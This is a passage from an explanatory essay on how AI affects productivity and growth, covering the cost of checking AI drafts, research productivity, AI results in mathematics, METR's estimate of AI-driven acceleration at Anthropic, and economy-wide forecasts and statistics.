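If a check takes an hour and a half and an undetected mistake loses 15 hours, checking saves time only when more than 10% of reports contain errors. Above that threshold, the analyst should check every report, and the limit in the table applies. Below it, the analyst can send the draft unchecked and accept an occasional loss. If a draft takes 15 minutes and 5% of reports contain errors, each report then takes an hour on average, including the time lost to mistakes. If 1% contain errors, the average is 24 minutes, compared with an hour and 45 minutes when the analyst checked everything. Once error rates fall below the threshold,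 better models would bring large gains again, after a period in which they seemed to bring almost none.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a false citation in a court filing costs the firm the equivalent of 1,500 hours, checking is worthwhile until fewer than one filing in a thousand contains a false citation. Rules can also keep checking time high however good the models get. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that someone has verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research.

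Firms may also stop checking too early. If customers bear nine tenths of the 15-hour loss, the firm loses only an hour and a half per mistake, and by this calculation checking is never worthwhile for the firm. Catalini and colleagues therefore want stricter liability, so that firms have a reason to check as much as society would want.

Imperfect drafts are also useful in some work. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, and each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over one of four tasks that a worker does equally well, the worker has a third more time for each of the others, and their combined quality rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.4 times its old level. Output therefore increases as long as AI does its task at least 42% as well as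 the worker did, a threshold that a legal brief with invented cases would not meet. But if checking the AI's work takes up all the time it freed, output rises only when the checked work is better than the worker's own.

### What measurement would settle it

Existing studies are hard to combine. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, Wittig (2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically used about five. Most of the studies that set out to measure productivity counted time or output, such as code written. Demirer and colleagues found that this part of the work had the largest gains and the least effect on finished software.

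A better measure would be the total human time per piece of work accepted and used, with separate figures for drafting, checking and fixing. Researchers would repeat it on the same tasks with each generation of models. If Frey is right, drafting time will keep falling, checking time will hardly change, and checking will take up nearly all the time that remains. If tests and better models solve the problem, checking time will also fall, with no increase in the errors that surface later. If checking time falls and later errors rise, firms are skipping checks they should make.

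METR has found that such a trial is getting harder to run, because a growing share of developers don't want to do half of their work without AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Its pilot also suggests comparing an older model with a newer one, which can show whether gains are shrinking from one generation to the next, but not the total gain from AI.

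The trial would also have to last long enough for mistakes to be discovered. METR's trials timed developers until they finished a task, but a software flaw may not appear until months later, when someone else has to find and fix it.

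## Does AI make research itself faster?

Researchers spend much of their week reading, writing and coding, and AI speeds up all three in other jobs. But the case for lasting growth also requires that researchers discover useful things faster and keep doing so after every laboratory has the same tools.

### The trend before AI

For decades countries have kept up growth by adding researchers, while each researcher achieved less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the product of two things:

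growth rate = number of researchers × growth per researcher

They call the second factor research productivity, and it fell in every area they studied. In their best-known case, computer chips, the density of transistors doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in chip research productivity at about 6.8% a year. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which also discusses the controversy over these findings. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, reached a similar conclusion outside the United States.

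Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip adds more transistors than all the earlier doublings together, so by that measure a chip researcher today achieves far more than one in 1971. But growth is measured as a percentage, and the percentage improvement per researcher has fallen.

Two estimates of r, the long-run return to research effort, come from the same figures. The number of chip researchers grew by 6.8% a year, doubling about every ten years, while chip density doubled every two. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, so r is about 5. In the whole economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep productivity growing by about 1.8% a year. Productivity doubles every 39 years at that rate, so r is about one third.

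If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then improved no further, a country could keep its old growth rate for 13 years without adding researchers. After that, it would have to start adding them again to maintain that rate.

### The steps that AI doesn't do

A research project includes choosing a question, reading earlier work, designing a test, running it and interpreting the result. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI can speed up such a project. (Charles Jones, who wrote the papers on weak links and on ideas getting harder to find, is a different economist.) In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit the whole project.

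The earlier formula for improving a fixed group of tasks shows how the three interact. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of the pace without AI, assuming that σ is 0.3 and that researchers can move to the steps AI doesn't do.

| Share of research work that AI does | AI twice as productive as people | AI ten times as productive | AI unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
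| 50% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.2 | 26.8 |

If AI does half the work at ten times a person's productivity, making it infinitely productive raises the pace of research only from 2.1 to 2.7 times what it would be without AI. Extending AI to 90% of the work at the original productivity would raise the pace to 6.2 times. Benjamin Jones calls the value to a field of a further gain in AI's ability the "marginal returns to intelligence". By this arithmetic, these returns are low where AI does few of the steps and high where it does nearly all of them, so they may differ greatly between cancer research and software design.

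Economists who accept this way of thinking can still disagree about the numbers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects no large change to science within ten years, with Charles Jones and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who expect much more. By late 2026 there was evidence on the question from several fields.

### Mathematics

Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, is the field where AI has come closest to doing every step of research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. The average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt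 cost as much, the total per success was about $1,000 to $11,000, at most a few weeks of a mathematician's salary.

One of the results concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper, the model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros lie on a single line.

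The zeta proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person only has to check that the nine-line statement expresses the intended theorem. Checking limits the gain from AI in much office work, but it takes almost no human effort for results like this one. About 42% of the release came with a complete Lean proof, and mathematicians had to check the rest by reading it.

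The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year had four. Most of AI's results were not counterexamples, even though a computer can search for a single case that refutes a general claim. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found about a fifth in OpenAI's release, or 78 of 372 problems.

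Counts like these can include old solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but that people had solved some of them years earlier and the site had not recorded it. Famous problems are less likely to have forgotten solutions, so the count of 32 should be more reliable.

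Mathematics also offers the first real evidence on why ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues suggested that researchers may have too much to learn before reaching the frontier, or may already have found the easy ideas. An AI model solved problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, often for the price of a short business trip, so at least some of the difficulty came from human limits rather than the problems themselves. The same results also fit the second explanation, because the model failed on nine problems in ten. The success rate of the next few models on those remaining problems would be stronger evidence than these first results.

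At the pace djbinder found, 32 problems every six months, the 68 problems left on the fixed list would be gone in little over a year. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Solving old questions very quickly is a level effect, and a growth effect would require mathematicians or machines to keep finding new questions worth answering.

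The economic value of these results is also unclear. Leech and colleagues rate the practical use of the zeta result as "none". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he thinks this objection misunderstands how mathematics helps the rest of science. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some of them practical. But people would first need a long time to understand hundreds of papers, unless AI does that work as well.

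### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research.

Someone who can now do a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours could do about 18% more work in the full 45. That is close to the 20% that Baily and colleagues assumed in 2023. If r is one third, a 20% increase would eventually add about 6% to the stock of ideas.

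People are poor judges of the time AI saves them, however. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, but it had slowed them down. In May 2026 METR criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports partly for this reason. Google also sells AI to scientists, though its researchers did publish findings that went against its commercial interest.

In the survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 hypotheses a year but only has the equipment to test 10. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 15, the backlog grows by five a year instead of two, and the laboratory still gets 10 results. The survey is consistent with limited testing capacity holding back research in this way, but it doesn't prove it, since a backlog can also grow because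 a grant ran out. The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI's output.

Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who had signed up for a version of ChatGPT for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, and after about a third of requests, scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes. Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, makes the same contrast in reporting the Google survey. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that tasks AI may not yet be very good at still constrain discovery.

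A longer list of hypotheses can help even a laboratory that can test only ten, because scientists can pick the best ten out of 15 instead of 12. If AI helped them choose, each experiment would be worth more. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models' own ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the best general models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, so the skill seems learnable. Reviewers' ratings are only a proxy for whether an idea is true, though. None of the models proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a supposed effect doesn't exist, unless prompted to.

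AI may also push scientists toward the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025, according to Physics World. Scientists who used AI published more, had more impact and advanced faster in their careers, but science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first, so AI may not have caused all of the career gains. The narrowing matters for growth because researchers who crowd into the same topics duplicate more of one another's work, which lowers λ in the idea production function.

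The most striking figures on AI's effect on laboratory science are unreliable. A 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that AI had helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, but MIT disavowed the paper in 2025 because it had no confidence in the data.

### AI that builds AI

AI research has the most detailed data because AI developers can use their own products in it and measure the results on benchmarks. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving.

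METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. The published part of the assessment relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

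The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, making its later progress look faster, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Other analyses of the data give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models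 on some measures. That speedup came from a new way of building models, and METR thinks such factors also played a part in late 2025.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. It reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report.

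### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress is harder than it sounds. If engineers produce 45 times as much code and models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra code might still not be wasted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so better methods had to supply all of the acceleration. If methods used to account for half of progress, they now have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If they accounted for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

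Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and multiply each other:

pace of better methods = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

With the same computing, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much work. To allow for uncertainty, one researcher assumes they improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work. She raises her estimate to about ten times as much work because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

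| At Anthropic | Multiple of the earlier level or pace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Over 45 | Company filing |
| Researchers' work | About 10 | Cotra's estimate |
| Improvement in methods | 2.5 to 3 | Cotra's estimate |
| Improvement in models on well-specified tasks | About 2 | METR's estimate |

On this account, much of the gap between 45 and 2 exists because code is only one of several inputs. Ten times the work is also a bigger gain than ten times the people. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, since people on a team of ten get in each other's way and together do much less than ten times the work of one.

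Cotra's steps don't explain the drop from 45 to 10. Lines of code are a poor measure of work because agents write long programs, and people now ask for tests and trial versions they would never have written by hand. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, developers with AI wrote 17 times as many lines but put out only 30% more releases. The gap at Anthropic also looks larger than it is because the two figures cover different periods. The figure of 45 is for the latest quarter, while METR's is an average over a year. Code output was presumably rising steeply during that year, so for most of it output was less than 45 times the old amount.

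The weak-link formula can also reproduce the gap. If coding made up 41% of the cost of AI research and became 45 times as productive, research would go twice as fast with σ at 0.3. With σ at 0.5, coding would need to make up only 34%. The two speedups alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases from each other, or from a third in which most of the extra code does nothing useful. It would help to have evidence on how often researchers run the code, or how much of it survives for a few months.

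The gap does not show that AI has reached its limit at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. If those parts are the weak link, automating them would be worth far more than writing more code, for the same reason that the bottom row of the first table is so much larger than the others.

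It is also uncertain how far the result applies outside benchmarks. Benchmarks test tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of these tests.

### Fields that test ideas on a computer and fields that can't

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into a series of stages, the last of which is testing. In software, AI can go through nearly all the stages on a computer and repeat the cycle thousands of times, but in drug discovery and chip design, testing requires physical processes that AI can't run digitally.

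| Field | What settles a question | What limits the pace once AI does the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof that a computer can check | Good questions, and time to understand the answers |
| Software | A test that the program passes or fails | Computing power, and people to review the result |
| AI models | A training run and its benchmark scores | Computing power for experiments |
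| Drugs | Trials in patients | Time for the drug to act, patients and money |
| Power plants and other large structures | Building one and running it | Permits, construction and money |

AI research is only partly like software work, because an experiment may use thousands of chips for weeks. Cotra's formula therefore includes computing as well as researchers' work.

The fields at the bottom of the table face delays that intelligence can't remove directly. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test in patients. If AI made the design instant, the wait would fall from 12 years to eight, and each drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. Robots could do more of the laboratory work, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years to see whether a cancer returns would still take five years.

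This argument applies to how long each drug takes and much less to how many arrive each year. Companies can run trials side by side if they can find the patients and the money. AI could also make trials more productive without making them shorter. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better selection by AI raised this to two in ten, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs. Laboratories and trials may therefore limit research less than the weak-link formulas suggest. Surveys of time saved and of backlogs can't detect such an effect, and trials of the drugs that companies are choosing with the newest models will take years to finish.

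Even a successful test doesn't raise productivity until people use the result. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues that ideas will continue to face barriers to implementation however many AI researchers produce them. It adds that rich countries have already greatly increased the number of human researchers. A cheaper reactor design doesn't lower electricity prices while the builder waits for a license. But such barriers existed throughout the period economists use to estimate r, so the estimate of one third already includes their usual effect. They would lower it further only if a surge in new ideas made the queues for approval longer.

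### What would show a lasting effect

In the long run, ideas grow at r times the growth rate of research effort, counting the work of both people and machines. If r is one third, research effort has to grow three percentage points a year faster, indefinitely, to keep productivity growth one point higher. The 18% gain that the surveyed scientists seem to have made would provide less than six years of that extra growth in effort. AI would have to deliver another gain of the same size every five or six years, including in fields where laboratories limit the pace.

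AI developers face the same diminishing returns on a shorter timescale. Cotra points out that AI has to speed up researchers more and more to keep models improving at the new pace, because the easy improvements run out sooner. METR's estimate covers one year. If everyone at Anthropic kept using the same tools and progress slipped back toward its old pace, AI would have had a level effect on the company's research, meaning a one-time gain. If progress stayed at twice the old pace for several years, either AI would have to be taking over a growing share of the work, or ideas in this field would have to be easier to find than they were in the economy at large.

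The measure that Bloom and colleagues used would be a good test elsewhere if economists counted spending on AI as research effort. Otherwise, a laboratory that replaced half its staff with an equally expensive computer would appear to have doubled its research productivity. If the effort needed for each doubling of chip density stopped rising on this broader measure, AI would have ended a trend of half a century. A fall in the number of chip researchers would not be enough to show this.

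In fields that need laboratories, evidence that AI speeds up research would have to come from the end of the process, with more drugs passing their trials and more new materials going into production for the same spending on tests. Counts of papers or hypotheses could rise sharply without any such gains. In mathematics, the evidence would be problems that nobody had thought to pose before 2026 and the uses that other scientists found for the answers.

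The answer will probably come first from fields that move fast. In the economy as a whole, a permanent rise in growth and a temporary one differ by only about one percent of output after ten years, as the earlier comparison of φ at 1 and at −2 showed. AI software improves so quickly that it should be possible to tell the two cases apart within a few years, if developers publish the figures.

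## From single tasks to the whole economy

Most forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity start from experiments on single tasks. Economists take the saving measured for writers or customer-support agents, estimate how much of the economy's work could have a similar saving, and multiply. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and cite a review in which forecasts range from 0.12 to 3.5 extra percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1% higher than without AI under the lowest forecast and about 40% higher under the highest.

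### Acemoglu's multiplication

The lowest forecast comes from Acemoglu, who used Hulten's theorem to turn task savings into a figure for the whole economy:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labor costs × labor's share of costs

The inputs that Acemoglu chose in 2024 came from other researchers' work:

- **19.9% of tasks are exposed.** Eloundou and colleagues had judged in 2023 which tasks a language model could speed up considerably.
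- **Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those.** Svanberg and colleagues estimated this share for computer vision, software that interprets images.
- **AI saves 27% of labor costs on a task.** This is the average of the 40% saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% gain in customer support.
- **Labor makes up 53.5% of the costs of exposed work.** The rest pays for equipment and buildings, on which the formula assumes no saving.

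The product is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI would do 4.6% of the economy's tasks at about 14% lower total cost, raising total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53% because the experiments mostly tested easy-to-learn tasks, in which it is clear what a good result looks like. Many other tasks, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, are hard to learn because they depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. The estimate would fall by that much if, for example, a quarter of the affected work yielded only a fifth of the saving measured in the experiments.

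The 0.07 points and Haskel and Corrado's 0.12 points are the same forecast, the first for TFP and the second for labor productivity. When TFP rises, firms also invest in more equipment, so labor productivity rises by more than TFP. Dividing the TFP gain by labor's share of costs gives a rough conversion, and 0.066 divided by 0.535 is 0.12. Many comparisons of AI forecasts mix the two measures, which exaggerates or hides real disagreements.

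### Ten times the gain from the same formula

A few months later, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth* and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
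| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The share of tasks exposed makes the biggest difference. Aghion and Bunel took their figure of 60% from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel assumed exposed work makes up a similar share of GDP. But a job may require many abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks AI can't finish, so 60% was probably too high for the models of 2024.

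The stronger objection to Acemoglu's estimate concerns the share of exposed tasks worth automating. His figure of 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make about half of the exposed tasks worth automating within ten years. Graphics chips got cheaper at nearly that rate between 2007 and 2024. This correction alone would roughly double Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.4% over ten years.

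To estimate the saving in labor costs, Aghion and Bunel included the 56% gain from the Copilot experiment, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow. They also used the customer-support gain after three months, about 25%, instead of the 14% from the first month. Their 40% average may be too high, because experienced developers in METR's trial were slower with AI in early 2025 and checking AI output can use up much of the time saved. It may also be too low, because models have improved a great deal since the experiments it is based on.

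Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If all four inputs are 50% too high, the result is about five times what it should be. Aghion and Bunel's ranges for the inputs give results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

They also made an estimate without task data, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. European productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points higher in the 1920s, when electricity spread, than before the First World War. In the United States, information technology made it 0.8 points higher between 1996 and 2007 than in the decade before. If AI is as important as either technology, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This method avoids multiplying guesses together, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity or computers, which is the main question.

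Other forecasts mostly fall between Acemoglu's and the historical comparison. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates gains for 65 US industries and up to 0.9 points for the whole economy, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an early forecast of 1.5 points by Goldman Sachs economists.

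Neither Acemoglu nor Aghion and Bunel include faster innovation in the formula. The formula measures the gain from making today's goods and services more cheaply, so any result is a level effect that arrives as firms adopt AI. Aghion and Bunel expect this gain to end once the whole economy uses AI, but they also expect AI to speed up the discovery of ideas and raise growth permanently. They could not quantify this second effect, so they suggest that 0.68 may be a lower bound.

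### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) extended the task formula into a model of the whole US economy. They published three scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Jones also wrote the weak-link papers.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, employ 62% of workers. The rest work in other occupations, such as builders and electricians, whose tasks AI does not affect in the model. A scenario consists mainly of assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves each time.

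| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
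| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model would grow by 2% a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, compares the modest scenario to the effect of the internet. It describes AI in the substantial scenario as able to do half of all knowledge work. In the model, however, AI does only about a fifth of all knowledge work, because people use it for 40% of what it can do.

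GDP rises much more than TFP because of investment. In the substantial scenario, businesses have 14% more capital in 2030 than they would without AI. The extra capital adds a little over 5 points to the 8.3% gain in GDP and TFP adds 3 points, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The GDP figures therefore depend on whether businesses can raise and install that much capital within a few years. Korinek and colleagues assume that they can do so faster than past saving rates suggest, because investors around the world pay for data centers and builders finish them in a year or two.

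MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which compares the inputs of these papers, puts the average TFP gain in the substantial scenario at 0.51 points a year over the six years to 2030, against 0.68 in Aghion and Bunel's forecast. Growth still reaches 5.4% because most of the gain arrives in the last two years, when adoption is fastest, and because investment surges at the same time.

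These growth rates therefore mostly reflect a one-time rise in the level of output that happens quickly. The model also includes an idea production function, but research adds very little before 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than without AI. If research effort stayed at its new level, the stock would eventually be about 10% higher. Once people used AI for everything it can do, growth in the model would fall back toward its old rate.

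Korinek and colleagues regard the small effect on innovation as a lower bound. In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but don't lead to further automation, which rules out the feedback loops in Korinek's work with Davidson. The model includes any effect of AI improving itself in the assumed savings per task. The scenarios therefore show how rapid adoption would affect the economy, but not whether AI would raise growth permanently.

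They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and when they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects, which is weak evidence about what will happen. Respondents also disagreed widely, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it and 49% expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

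Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues used its model Claude to help with research and writing, and they relied partly on data about how people use Claude to measure which tasks AI affects. But the paper includes a modest scenario close to Acemoglu's estimate, and mass unemployment would be a poor selling point for AI. The paper's starting value for the saving per task is also only about a quarter of what researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude.

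### What the statistics show so far

US labor productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. Output rose without an increase in hours worked. One quarter is weak evidence of the trend, though, because the rate was 2.1% in the second quarter.

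| Period | Growth of US output per hour (annual rate) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but it is about equal to the average since 1947, and the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Four Federal Reserve staff economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup likely reflects earlier factors. They did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They found that most firms still use AI little or not at all, but they think it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

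The task formula gives a similar answer for the present. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. With their starting values for the saving per task, AI has raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024. That is less than 0.2 points a year, too little to see in the national figures. But the total gain is already about half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. If these estimates are roughly right, his forecast is too low, even though the statistics show no clear effect of AI.

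Revisions make small effects even harder to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% a month later. Growth over the year went from 2.1% in the bureau's earlier summary to 2.4%. In March 2026, the bureau cut its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. The last two revisions, of 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, are each at least as large as AI's estimated yearly contribution so far.

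Two other details in the December figures might point to AI. Labor's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect a fall if machines were taking over work, but the share has been falling for decades. Manufacturing productivity was also slightly lower than a year earlier, so the gains came from elsewhere, including the offices where people use AI most. But the same pattern could have other causes, such as cautious hiring. The economy added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, Reuters).

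Building AI also adds to GDP, whether or not anyone uses it productively. A new data center counts as investment, and building it uses workers and equipment that could have done something else. Rapid GDP growth during a building boom is therefore not evidence that AI has made accountants or engineers more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may look worse than it is while firms learn to use a new technology. In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this the productivity J-curve, after a graph that dips before it rises. Electric motors also took time to raise productivity, while factories reorganized around them.

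The dip occurs because statisticians count the hours people spend reorganizing work but mostly don't count the result as output. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For a year, ten of them redesign the company's procedures, clean up its data and train their colleagues to use AI. Afterwards, the ten return to their normal work and all 100 employees produce 10% more.

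| | Before | During the reorganization | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Value of the new procedures created that year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per employee | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Output per employee, counting the procedures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The official figures would show productivity falling 10% and then rising 22%, when it actually stayed the same and then rose 10%. The measured rise overstates the benefit as much as the measured fall understates it, so a surge after a long delay could also mislead people about how good the technology is.

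There is some evidence of the pattern for AI. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) cites a 2025 Census Bureau paper that found the pattern among early users of AI in industry. Those firms mostly used older kinds of AI in factories, however. Generative AI may need less reorganization because people can start using it in a browser.

The J-curve is hard to test with national figures because it explains both slow growth now and fast growth later. Someone who expects large gains can always say the economy is still in the dip. A better test is whether firms that spent heavily on reorganizing did worse at first and clearly better a few years later. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 and 2024 have not pulled ahead by the end of the decade, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation for slow growth.

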